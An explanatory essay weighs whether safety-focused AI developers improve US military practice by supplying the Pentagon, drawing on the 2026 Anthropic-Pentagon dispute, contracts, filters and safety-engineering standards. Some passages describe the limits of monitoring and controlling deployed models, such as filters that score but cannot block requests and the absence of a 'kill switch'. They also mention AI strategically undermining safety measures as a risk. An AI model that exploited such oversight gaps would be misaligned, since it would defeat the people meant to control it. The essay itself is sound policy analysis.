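# Do safety-focused AI developers improve military practice by taking part in it?

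## The claim, the parties and the terms

General-purpose AI models are computer systems that can write text and software, analyse documents and, when connected to other tools, carry out tasks with little supervision. The companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, are called frontier developers. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since that September) made agreements worth up to $200 million each with all four companies. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened one of its lawsuits against the Pentagon, gives the terms. Anthropic's founders started the company in 2021 on the principle that the most capable AI systems should also be the safest.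 People who share that principle disagree about whether such a company does any good by selling to a military.

Supporters of participation argue that careful developers make military AI safer, and democracies stronger, by supplying the military instead of staying out. They reason that armed forces will adopt AI anyway, and that a developer that knows where its models fail can warn the military against unsuitable uses, write limits into its contracts, and teach officials and their overseers what the technology can do. A company that stays out can do none of this, they argue, and authoritarian states will not hold back because it does. In its July 2026 principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI wrote that "democratic accountability requires democratic capacity", meaning that a government must have and understand powerful AI to govern it or defend against it. Anthropic's chief executive,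 Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies. In the same statement, he refused the Pentagon two uses of Claude.

Critics answer that a developer's reputation for safety is no evidence that its product is safe for a military task. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that AI companies have replaced established safety engineering with looser methods of their own while keeping its vocabulary, so that officials may approve systems with only "a veneer of safety". Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry's power, believe democratic institutions should decide how much risk to life is acceptable, rather than companies with a product to sell. They also argue that haste, justified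 as a race with China, could leave the United States with less dependable defences. Brianna Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, argues in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that companies have tried to fill a gap in public rules with private usage policies, and that contracts are no substitute for the missing rules.

The Pentagon's leadership wants the models without the conditions. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to add a term to the department's AI contracts allowing "any lawful use" of a model. The following month, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them and who "would never hold any veto power"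 over it. There is also a democratic case for this position, since voters can remove a president but not a supplier's board. Amodei concedes much of this case, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The two sides disagree about whether a limit on a whole category of use, accepted by both in advance, amounts to a company making such a decision.

Several other groups have a stake. Integrators, of which Palantir is the best known, build models into the software that analysts and planners use. Safety engineers, whose tradition Khlaaf and West defend, have long experience of showing that reactors, aircraft and weapons are safe enough to use. Employees of the developers have also taken positions. In March 2026, after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, staff of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in its support.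 The designation lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its contracts and its contractors' work. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists briefs for Anthropic from the American Civil Liberties Union and from a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Supporting Anthropic in this case does not imply accepting the participation argument, since one can think that the government punished Anthropic unlawfully and that Anthropic should not have been selling to it.

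### From the developer to the military user

Soldiers and analysts rarely deal with the developer. In the partnership that Anthropic and Palantir announced with Amazon Web Services in November 2024, Anthropic trained the Claude model, Amazon supplied the cloud computing, and Palantir built Claude into its own AI platform. Palantir ran that platform in an environment with an Impact Level 6 accreditation, the Pentagon's security grade for cloud systems that hold secret information. Government users worked in Palantir's software, where Claude sorted data, found patterns and reviewed documents. The accreditation covers data protection and does not assess whether the model's answers are reliable enough for any particular military purpose.

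A developer can try to set conditions at several points along this chain. The most familiar are the contract and the usage policy, the developer's published rules on what customers may do with its models. Anthropic wrote a looser version of its policy for the Pentagon's work, which allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's agreement on this policy was with the companies whose platforms carried Claude, so the terms reached the people using the model through an intermediary. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the policy as "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce and no direct way to monitor.

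A developer can also train a model to decline certain requests, and the model will keep that behaviour even on a network the developer cannot access. But the model can judge a request only from the information it is given, and a request to rank a list of locations may not reveal what the ranking is for. The customer may also want fewer refusals. Anthropic trained Claude Gov, its version for national security agencies, to refuse less often than the commercial model when the work involves classified documents or military operations.

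Filters are separate programs that monitor a model's inputs and outputs. On the commercial version of Claude, they can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful as it happens, and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a reduced version gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the filter cannot stop anything. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told a federal appeals court that it has no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed a model. OpenAI claims a stronger position in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which describes a cloud-only deployment where OpenAI operates and updates the filters itself and can "independently verify" that the customer respects its limits. This is OpenAI's own account, and the company acknowledged in its July principles that its view into highly sensitive settings "may appropriately be limited".

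The last place is the customer's premises, where OpenAI says that engineers with security clearances will work alongside government users. It says cleared safety researchers will also be involved. People on site can notice things that a filter misses, but how much they can do about them depends on the contract, which neither party had published in full when Rosen wrote in March 2026.

Without such access, a developer may see so little of how its model is used that it has to ask, as Anthropic did after the US raid that seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The press reported that forces had used Claude during the operation through Palantir. According to Scientific American, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether this was so, and the question caused alarm at the Pentagon. Anthropic disputes that the inquiry signalled disapproval of the operation.

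### Assurance, with a lift as the example

Assurance means showing, with evidence, that a system is safe and reliable enough for a stated use. For a passenger lift, this includes showing that the emergency brake will catch the car if the cable breaks.

Someone must first decide how often the lift's brake may fail. That figure is the risk threshold, the highest risk that those responsible may accept without acting. Engineers often express such thresholds as safety integrity levels. At level 3, a protective device fails between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 of the times it is needed. Measurement alone cannot settle which level a lift needs, because the answer depends on how much danger the public will accept and for what benefit. Khlaaf and West take this point from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought that in a democracy the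 technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and that society's representatives should decide whether to accept it.

The next step is checking, which the Pentagon calls test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification checks whether the brake meets its specification, such as gripping at the stated speed and load. Validation checks whether it works in the building where it will be used, with dust on the rails and too many passengers in the car. The threshold determines how much testing is enough. To be 95% confident that a brake fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies, a tester who relies on trials alone needs about 3,000 in a row without a failure, under realistic conditions.

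A safety case brings this together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. For the lift, it would list the possible faults, the safeguards against each, the test results and the remaining risk, so that an inspector could challenge any step. Using the same brake in a mine shaft would require a new safety case because the environment is different.

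A general-purpose model fits this scheme badly. Its selling point is that it has no single stated use, but an engineer needs one to write a safety case. Its behaviour also varies, and Anthropic notes in its own complaint that a model may give two different responses to the same prompt. Assurance may still be possible for a particular military tool that contains a model, but the work would have to start from that tool and its task. The developer, several steps up the supply chain, may know neither.

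### Degrees of autonomy

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a military decision that a person makes. Most of the work that Amodei lists for Claude at the Pentagon, such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, is of this kind. A partly autonomous weapon carries out some steps itself, such as steering towards a target that a person has chosen. A fully autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without a human decision. Amodei calls partly autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy. He accepts that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical too, but objects that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to power them.

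The boundaries are less firm than the definitions suggest. In its July principles, OpenAI asks for "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, but says that this does not require a human to decide on every action a system takes. People may instead decide beforehand what type of target a system may engage, for how long and in what area. A weapon that then selected individual targets within those limits would be fully autonomous under the definition above, and OpenAI's wording does not rule it out.

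Decision support can also come close to autonomy in practice. An officer who approves recommended targets faster than he can examine them is making the decisions only formally, and OpenAI itself warns that reviewers may defer to a system's output or lack the time to assess it. This matters because the models are already used for decision support. Rosen points out that militaries have used AI to help generate targets in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing of lethal autonomous systems, but these uses fall below the threshold of lethal autonomy, and Rosen judges that neither law nor policy has properly addressed the harm they can do to civilians. The most prominent dispute between developers and the Pentagon is therefore about autonomous weapons, which account for little or none of the military's known use of frontier models today.

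### What would count as improvement

The same four tests apply to every case. The first is **better testing before use**. A developer's involvement passes if it leads someone to test the system for the intended military task, against a threshold set beforehand, with the power to withhold the system. Security accreditations and general benchmark scores do not meet this standard. Anthropic has told the appeals court that the Pentagon can test its models before deployment. That is useful, but passing depends on whether officials do so and how they act on a bad result.

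The next kind of evidence is **limits that hold when the customer objects**. A ban on something the customer never wanted to do is weak evidence. Stronger evidence is a ban that stays in place after the customer asks to remove it, whether because the customer gives way, a technical barrier works or a court enforces the ban. A developer that keeps to its principle and loses the contract has acted consistently, but that alone does not change what the military does.

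**Outside checking** means that someone other than the developer and the user can see how the military uses a model and act on what they find. This could be an inspector general, a congressional committee, a court or an independent assessor with the right clearance. According to Khlaaf and West, the obstacle is that corporate secrecy about the model combines with military secrecy about its use. OpenAI has accepted the principle, writing that it should not deploy powerful systems where no appropriate body can meaningfully oversee them. Evidence of outside checking would be access that an overseer has actually obtained.

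The last test is whether there are **rules that outlast one contract**. Contracts expire, and parties can renegotiate them. A statute is harder to undo, and a Pentagon directive falls somewhere between the two because it is internal policy, not law, as Rosen notes of Directive 3000.09. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says the company supports legislation on some of the highest-risk military uses of AI. Such lobbying could do more lasting good than any contract clause if Congress acts.

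These tests concern how the military uses AI. Whether supplying the military keeps democracies ahead of China is a separate question that needs different evidence, and a developer could succeed at one and fail at the other. Each test also requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the developer had stayed out, which nobody can observe. Hegseth's remark about other vendors supports arguments both for and against taking part. If a less careful company is ready to take the work, staying out may protect no one. But a supplier that the customer can easily replace has little power to insist on anything.

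## Why developers and security advocates say careful companies should take part

The argument for taking part combines two older concerns. People in national security feared that the United States would fall behind China, and developers feared what their own technology could do in careless or hostile hands. A person can have either fear without the other, and the two do not always justify the same course of action.

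### How the argument developed

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI, and urged the armed forces to be ready to use the technology widely by 2025. It also called for better testing, which it treated largely as the government's job. It argued for buying from private companies because they had the technology, a reason that would also apply to a careless company.

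Developers took up the theme in 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the Washington Post that July about a race between democratic and authoritarian visions of AI. GZERO Media (2024) noted that the argument was not new but his proposals on cybersecurity, infrastructure and global governance were more detailed than before. In October, Amodei extended the idea to military power in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly and slow its adversaries down. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share the civilian benefits with countries that supported it, until its rivals decided they were better off not competing. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes and responds to the passage in *The Hopium Wars*.

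OpenAI (2024) published its own position in the same month, on the day the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security. It wrote that democracies should continue to lead in AI, and that it wanted to help set norms for the technology's use in national security "with transparency and care". OpenAI thus claimed, as the commission had not, that the supplier's own standards would affect how governments behave.

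Amodei then made the strategic case to the incoming Trump administration with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. They argued that the first countries to build such systems would gain a lasting advantage because gains in AI compound. Most of the article concerns export controls on chips. Its only recommendation on military use, near the end, is that the government should deploy AI to work more efficiently and strengthen national defence.

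Amodei made this argument most fully in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He wrote that he saw no way to defeat autocracies in the age of AI except to arm democracies with the tools to do it, and gave this as the reason Anthropic supplies defence and intelligence agencies. But he also listed democratic governments among the threats, second only to the Chinese Communist Party. AI tools need few operators, so a government could use them against its own citizens without the cooperation of the many soldiers and officials who might refuse. His rule was to use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

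### From statements to contracts

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on use for "military and warfare" from its usage policy, keeping narrower bans on developing weapons and harming people. The change allowed work such as a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to help defenders protect critical networks. In the October statement giving its reasons, OpenAI said its policies still prohibited anyone from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. It also said its product policy and national security teams reviewed each proposed use.

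About six weeks later, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a US company that makes drones, sensors and the software that connects them. The companies planned to use OpenAI's models to improve systems that detect, assess and respond to hostile drones. The purpose was defensive, and protecting troops from explosive drones is among the easiest military uses to justify. But shooting down a drone destroys property, so the partnership was already hard to reconcile with the October wording.

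In July 2025 the Pentagon announced its $200 million awards to the four frontier developers. OpenAI had disclosed its award in June, and Google had dropped its pledge against weapons work in February. The Pentagon was now paying all four to develop similar prototypes of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, for a range of military and administrative work. Using several suppliers is sensible for a buyer that does not want to depend on one, and it also weakened each company's bargaining position.

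By July 2026 OpenAI had changed its position again. It wrote in its principles for national security partnerships that it did not categorically exclude offensive military operations or work related to targeting, although it promised heightened scrutiny for targeting work. It called the principles an evolution in its approach, prompted by changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and the global threat environment. Those may be good reasons, but over two and a half years OpenAI's general rules moved towards what the customer wanted.

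The participation argument rests on five premises, which need different evidence.

### The military will adopt AI anyway

This premise is true only if the Pentagon goes on using AI for much the same purposes when a developer stays away. There is good evidence that it does when only one company stays away. OpenAI says it held back from a contract for classified work until early 2026 because it did not think its safeguards were ready. In the meantime the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude on classified networks, so OpenAI's caution, though it may have been wise, did not keep frontier models out of secret military work.

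The premise that armed forces will adopt AI whatever developers do is weaker when applied to the whole industry or to a specific use. Armed forces adopt AI for translation, maintenance schedules, intelligence analysis and choosing targets, and not all of these uses are certain to go ahead if developers refuse to support them. If every capable developer refused to support one of them, the Pentagon would have to build its own model, use a weaker one that anyone can download, or wait. If the military delayed or dropped a use because no suitable supplier would support it, that would be evidence against the premise.

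A joint refusal may not be realistic, but agreement on a few narrow uses seems at least conceivable, because OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that several other frontier developers generally shared its main limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) has since called for slowing the pace at which developers improve their models. It is hard to argue that the industry can restrain itself in this way but that no one can control its military sales.

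### A less careful supplier would fill the gap

One argument for taking part is that if a careful company stays out, a less careful one will replace it. Evidence for this would have to show that the replacement sells the same thing with weaker conditions or less testing, not just that a replacement exists.

The events of February 2026 come close to a test of the fear that a careless company will replace a careful one that leaves. On the 26th, Amodei published his refusal to drop Anthropic's two limits, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The next day, OpenAI became the replacement when it reached its agreement for classified work. OpenAI maintains that this agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Whether the fear was justified in this case depends on whether that claim is right. If it is, Anthropic's departure left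 the Pentagon with the more careful supplier.

OpenAI described the same episode differently. It said that other developers had reduced their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. By that account, OpenAI was the careful company stepping in where others had been lax. Any developer can describe itself this way, and its opinion of its competitors is poor evidence. An outsider would need to compare the terms, the test results and the record of use, most of which is secret.

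The argument that someone else would do the work supports taking part only if the careful developer does something the other company would not, such as withholding a model from a task it cannot do reliably. The developer must also accept that it may lose the contract by doing so. If it behaves exactly as the other company would have, its involvement may add no harm, which is often a fair reply to an accusation, but it also brings no benefit.

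### Suppliers learn things and officials listen to them

OpenAI expects to teach officials and overseers what AI can do and where it fails, partly through contract negotiations and daily operational work. This is plausible, because a developer's engineers know things about their model that aren't in any manual, and they learn about military work by seeing some of it.

The premise would be supported by a decision that changed because a supplier raised a problem that an outsider could not have raised. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon planned to convene a working group of frontier developers, cloud companies and the Pentagon's own policy and operational staff. The plan gives suppliers a regular way to raise concerns, but it does not yet show that anyone has acted on them. The published list of members also leaves out independent safety engineers and the bodies that oversee the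 Pentagon, who would have less reason than suppliers to please it.

One known case counts against the premise that taking part gives a developer influence. Amodei says that Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make autonomous weapons more reliable, and that the Pentagon did not accept. Anthropic was then the most established frontier developer on classified networks, and the offer addressed a weakness Anthropic had warned about. If the Pentagon did not accept such an offer from a supplier in that position, access alone is not enough to produce influence.

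Developers can also take what they have learned to Congress and the public. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed requiring autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and senior human overseers. This could mean giving a legal review panel or the courts an "off switch", or training the systems to answer to legitimate authority. He also proposed banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and ending the government's bulk analysis of personal data it buys from private companies. Experience of defence work may have improved these proposals. But academics and civil liberties groups can make similar ones without selling to the military, so the proposals are weak evidence that a developer has to be a supplier to be heard.

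### The supplier's practices spread to the customer

This premise is the most ambitious because it depends on the military changing its own habits. Amodei describes Anthropic's general strategy as a "race to the top", in which one company shows that it can be careful and still succeed, and others then have to compete on safety. If the strategy works at the Pentagon, rival suppliers will match a careful developer's conditions, and officials will write those conditions into their own rules. The best evidence of this would be a condition that remained in force after the supplier that introduced it had left.

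OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the terms of OpenAI's contract to every AI company. If the Pentagon agreed, those terms would become a common standard. In August 2026 OpenAI also announced an initiative to help the bodies that oversee national security agencies keep up with AI. It argued that small teams using paper-era methods cannot review systems that operate at machine speed. That seems right, and better tools for overseers could do real good. A case in which an overseer used such tools to find a problem and got it corrected would be evidence that they work. One risk is that an inspector who depends on a developer's software to check how an agency uses that developer's models is not fully independent of the company.

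Habits can also spread from the customer to the supplier. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered that its AI contracts include an "any lawful use" term, which was also a common standard, but one written by the buyer. OpenAI's changing rules on military work fit the same pattern. Neither fact proves that developers have no influence, but a fair test has to count influence in both directions, and the public record from 2024 to mid-2026 contains more examples of the military changing developers than of developers changing the military.

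### Democracies must lead

In a May 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI because the leaders can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Amodei focuses more on military power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy and another 10 million on making drones. He compares a country three years behind in such technology to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he adds that AI will help build better AI, so a leader could pull further ahead, and that he is not confident nuclear weapons would still deter such an opponent.

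Even if all this is correct, it does not by itself show that a developer should supply the military. The measures these writers stress most would restrict China's supply of chips. Amodei calls blocking the sale of chips and chip-making tools perhaps the most important single action available. In written testimony to senators in December 2025, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic said that if they remembered one point from the hearing, it should be about access to advanced AI chips (Chhabra, 2025). *As Trump Reshapes AI Policy* (Egan, Scharre and Chilukuri, 2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned of Chinese investment, evasion of export controls and theft of AI secrets. A developer could lobby for strict export controls and guard its secrets well without selling to the Pentagon.

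The argument leaves out a step, which is that a lead in AI research protects nobody until armed forces can use it. That claim is reasonable and can be tested. Frontier models would have to make US forces measurably better at something that matters for deterring or defeating an attack. Careful developers would have to add to that advantage by taking part, which they would not if other companies could supply equally good models. The advantage would also have to last long enough to matter before China caught up or found a way to counter it.

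Critics dispute different parts of the premise. Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* that if the West races for superiority, China will race too, and both will cut corners on safety before anyone knows how to control the most powerful systems. Both sides would then lose, whichever builds them first. A critic in Current Affairs objects that Amodei describes the terrible power of these systems and then works to give it to the world's most lethal military, based on a crude division between good democracies and bad autocracies. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks what a lead in AI would consist of, and how a modest advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

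The premise that democracies must lead can also support the conclusion that careful developers should drop their conditions. If the race is desperate, negotiating restrictions uses up time that democracies need, and a supplier that sets no conditions seems more patriotic. Amodei avoids this conclusion only because he thinks a democracy could win the race and still use its AI against its own people. The case for careful suppliers, rather than merely capable ones, depends on the fear of that abuse at least as much as on the fear of losing the race.

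### Leverage and the problem of replacement

Two of the premises are hard to reconcile, because the more easily the Pentagon could replace a company with another, the less it needs to listen to that company.

A supplier that is easy to replace can keep only the conditions that its military customer hardly minds. In a simple model, let *c* be the most the military would pay to avoid a supplier's condition, given the uses it has to give up and its dislike of taking terms from a company. Let *s* be the cost of switching to another supplier. A military that weighs only these two amounts will accept the condition while *c* is smaller than *s*, and will replace the supplier once *c* is larger. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Pentagon would pay up to $5 million over the life of a contract to avoid a condition, and that switching would cost $50 million in new security approvals, rebuilt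 software and retraining. The Pentagon will accept the condition. If rival models are already running on the same network, switching may cost only $2 million, and the Pentagon will replace the supplier.

Some of those conditions may still be valuable. The Pentagon does not want weapons that hit the wrong target, so a developer who shows that an AI model is unreliable may persuade officials without threatening to leave. In the model, *c* is then zero or negative. The argument for participation looks most plausible to an outsider in these cases, where persuasion depends more on knowledge and trust than on bargaining power. Such persuasion helps much less when the Pentagon wants a use that the developer thinks is wrong, such as surveillance that works as intended.

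Defenders reply that a company can make itself hard to replace by being first or technically best. The first supplier on a classified network has cleared staff, software built around its model and users who know it. The best supplier offers something the alternatives cannot match. Both advantages raise *s*. Amodei appealed to them when he listed Anthropic's firsts, on classified networks and at the national laboratories, and asked the Pentagon to reconsider given the "substantial value" of its technology. Confirming the reply would take a case in which the customer accepted a condition it disliked because losing the supplier would be worse.

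Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon offer limited support for this argument. According to Amodei, the company's contracts had never included the two uses that it later refused, so it began on restricted terms. Once the Pentagon had three other frontier developers under contract, it demanded that Anthropic drop those restrictions. The timing fits the idea that leverage lasts only while rivals are absent, although the policy change of January 2026 could by itself explain the demand. Amodei also wrote that, to his knowledge, the two exceptions had not held back the military's use of Claude. If so, they had little practical effect, and the Pentagon objected largely to the principle of a supplier setting limits, an objection that technical superiority would do little to overcome.

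Being hard to replace also carries risks. A government that depends on a supplier may try to compel it instead of accepting its terms. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence. A supplier's strongest source of bargaining power is the ability to cut off its model, but a responsible supplier will hesitate to do so in the middle of an operation because it could endanger soldiers. Amodei promised a smooth transition if the Pentagon chose another provider, which was probably right but gave up most of the bargaining power that came from being first.

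Developers could gain more by all insisting on the same limits, because the Pentagon could not then avoid them by switching suppliers. OpenAI moved toward this when it asked that its terms be open to all. But a single capable company willing to accept fewer limits would give the Pentagon a way around them. A statute would prevent this because it would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose.

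### What the commercial motive shows

Developers and many other advocates of this argument profit from the policies it recommends. The first example in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* is Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI and has sold its services to the Pentagon. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the AI war. The investor Marc Andreessen cited the danger of Chinese dominance in an essay against safety regulation. The National Security Commission on AI included senior figures from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all companies with an interest in government computing contracts.

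The direct payments are modest for the largest developers. Anthropic's Pentagon award was worth up to $200 million, about 0.1 per cent of the $183 billion at which investors valued the company in September 2025. The indirect benefits may matter more. Military work can reassure other cautious customers and earn goodwill from officials who also regulate the company. Reputation matters to investors too, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic filed a draft for a public share offering in June 2026.

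The argument can be true even if companies profit from making it, and its premises should be judged on the evidence. But the profit motive does affect how much weight to give a developer's own word, particularly on whether its safeguards work or its rivals are careless, because it has the most to gain from those claims and the public is least able to check them.

Some of Anthropic's conduct is hard to explain by money alone. Amodei says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and it risked its Pentagon business rather than drop the two limits. These choices are decent evidence that its leaders mean what they say. But their sincerity doesn't show that supplying the military makes its practice safer, because sincere people can be wrong about the effects of what they do, and they are more likely to be wrong when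 the mistaken belief is good for business.

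## The AI Now Institute's objection that taking part weakens safety assurance

Khlaaf and West argued in April 2025 that developers known for safety bring the language of safety to military work without safer practice, and that the language itself does harm. Supporters of participation assume that these developers do bring safer practice. Khlaaf once worked as a safety engineer at OpenAI, one of these developers.

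### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and West rely on Chauncey Starr partly because he was clearly not an opponent of military technology. He helped develop Little Boy, the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, and thought President Truman was right to use it. He later worked on commercial nuclear power during the arms race with the Soviet Union, and even then he did not think urgency entitled engineers to set the acceptable level of risk.

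Starr's rule was that engineers measure a risk and society's representatives decide whether to accept it, but he showed with an example that even adding up harm depends on what people value. Suppose one accident disables a single person for a year, and another disables 365 people for a day each. The total is 365 days in both cases. On what Starr called an individual scale, the first accident is worse, because each further day of disability does more harm to the same person than the last. He thought that autocracies and military organisations lean towards a societal scale, which is based on the total, while democracies use a mixture of both.

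The choice of scale could change a decision about a targeting tool. The tool might reduce the expected number of deaths in a campaign while greatly increasing the danger to people whose dialect it misunderstands. An engineer can measure both effects but has no special authority to say whether the trade-off is fair.

For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit equal to the risks people accept in ordinary life, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. His design target was at least a thousand times lower. According to Khlaaf and West, elected representatives, regulators and experts then settled most American safety thresholds through broad deliberation. This history is slightly idealised for weapons, given Starr's own remark about military organisations. Governments have not yet set thresholds for AI, and Khlaaf and West concede that agreeing on them could take years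 or decades. In the meantime, developers have set their own standards. Khlaaf and West want the military to keep its existing standards, such as MIL-STD-882, which sets out how the Pentagon should remove hazards and defines how much remaining risk is acceptable.

Starr wanted decision-makers to interpret public attitudes, among other things. The Progressive's *End the Use of AI in Warfare* (2026) cites a poll by the advocacy group Public Citizen, in which three-quarters of respondents thought AI too unreliable to trust with life-or-death military decisions. The poll result doesn't establish how reliable AI would have to be, so someone with public authority would still have to translate that distrust into a numerical threshold.

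### How the words changed

Khlaaf and West use the term "safety revisionism" for the replacement of established safety methods and terms with looser ones. They begin with the word "safety", which to an engineer means that the risk of a system harming people, the environment or important assets is tolerable where it operates. AI developers often use the word for whether a model follows human intentions and whether dangerous abilities might spread. A targeting model could follow its operator's instructions, refuse to help a terrorist build a weapon, and still mistake an ambulance for an army lorry.

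The term safety case has changed in a similar way. A traditional safety case, like the lift's, starts from a threshold that someone has already set. Google DeepMind reversed this order in its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks from its most capable models, which described "a robustness target set based on a safety case". Khlaaf and West object that a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target, and cannot also set that target. A company that derives the target from its own safety case can choose one that its system already meets.

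Their other example comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to the dangers of its models. The policy used the term "affirmative case" for an argument that a model will not, on its own initiative, "strategically undermine our safety measures or cause large-scale catastrophe". Khlaaf and West point out that this claim has no numerical threshold and leaves words such as "undermine" and "catastrophe" undefined. It also isn't tied to a particular use. A traditional claim might be that a translation tool, used by trained analysts on radio traffic in one dialect, will reverse the meaning of fewer than one message in 1,000, which a tester could check within days.

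Red-teaming once meant staging a realistic attack on an organisation to see whether its staff could detect it and respond. In AI it usually means trying to get a model to produce harmful output, so that the developer can adjust the safeguards. This can uncover real faults, but finding no more harmful answers does not show how often the model will fail at a military task or how serious the failures would be.

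Khlaaf and West worry most about the effect on duty holders, the defence term for people responsible for managing a risk. A duty holder who sees "safety case" in a supplier's document may assume that the supplier has met the usual military standard. Khlaaf and West present this as a likely consequence and do not describe an official who made the mistake. An approval file showing that someone had accepted a developer's framework in place of test results for the task would be much stronger evidence.

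A reputation for safety may not have been what won the developers the Pentagon's approval. In July 2025 the Pentagon offered all four frontier developers awards of the same maximum size, although their safety frameworks "vary in rigor and detail", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. If officials mainly wanted capable models, they might have approved them without any reassuring language about safety. Khlaaf and West also criticise public bodies, including the Pentagon's own Task Force Lima, for testing general capabilities, so the developers are not the only source of the problem.

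The contracts give the objection more support. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. The four companies were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", and the contracts describe them as having "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". Khlaaf told The Intercept that little evidence supported the companies' forecasts so far, and that asking companies to report the risks of their own products creates a conflict of interest.

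Starr's rule allows a technologist to forecast risks, as long as someone else decides whether to accept them. But the person deciding needs a way to check the forecast. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, questions whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to examine many proprietary systems. An official without that data would formally make the decision but depend on the seller for the facts.

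### What a safety integrity level demands

An example with invented figures shows how much evidence the older tradition requires. Suppose out-of-date records cause a planning staff to propose a school or hospital as a target four times a year. The military adds an AI model that checks every proposed target and flags protected sites. The responsible authority accepts no more than one missed site in 500 years, or 0.002 a year. The model must therefore reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000 (4 ÷ 0.002), so it may miss at most one protected site in 2,000, or 0.05 per cent. This puts it at safety integrity level 3.

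The calculation that gave 3,000 trials for the lift's brake also applies to the checker. If the checker's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below *p*, the tester needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent, which takes about 3/*p* trials when *p* is small. The levels and factors below are from Khlaaf and West, and the last column applies the formula to the highest failure rate each level allows.

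| Safety integrity level | Failures when needed | Risk-reduction factor | Failure-free trials to show the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | about 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | about 30,000 |

The checker in the example has to do better than the minimum for level 3, so it would need to correctly flag a protected site in each of about 6,000 trials. If it misses one, reaching the same confidence would take about 9,500 trials in total, with no second miss.

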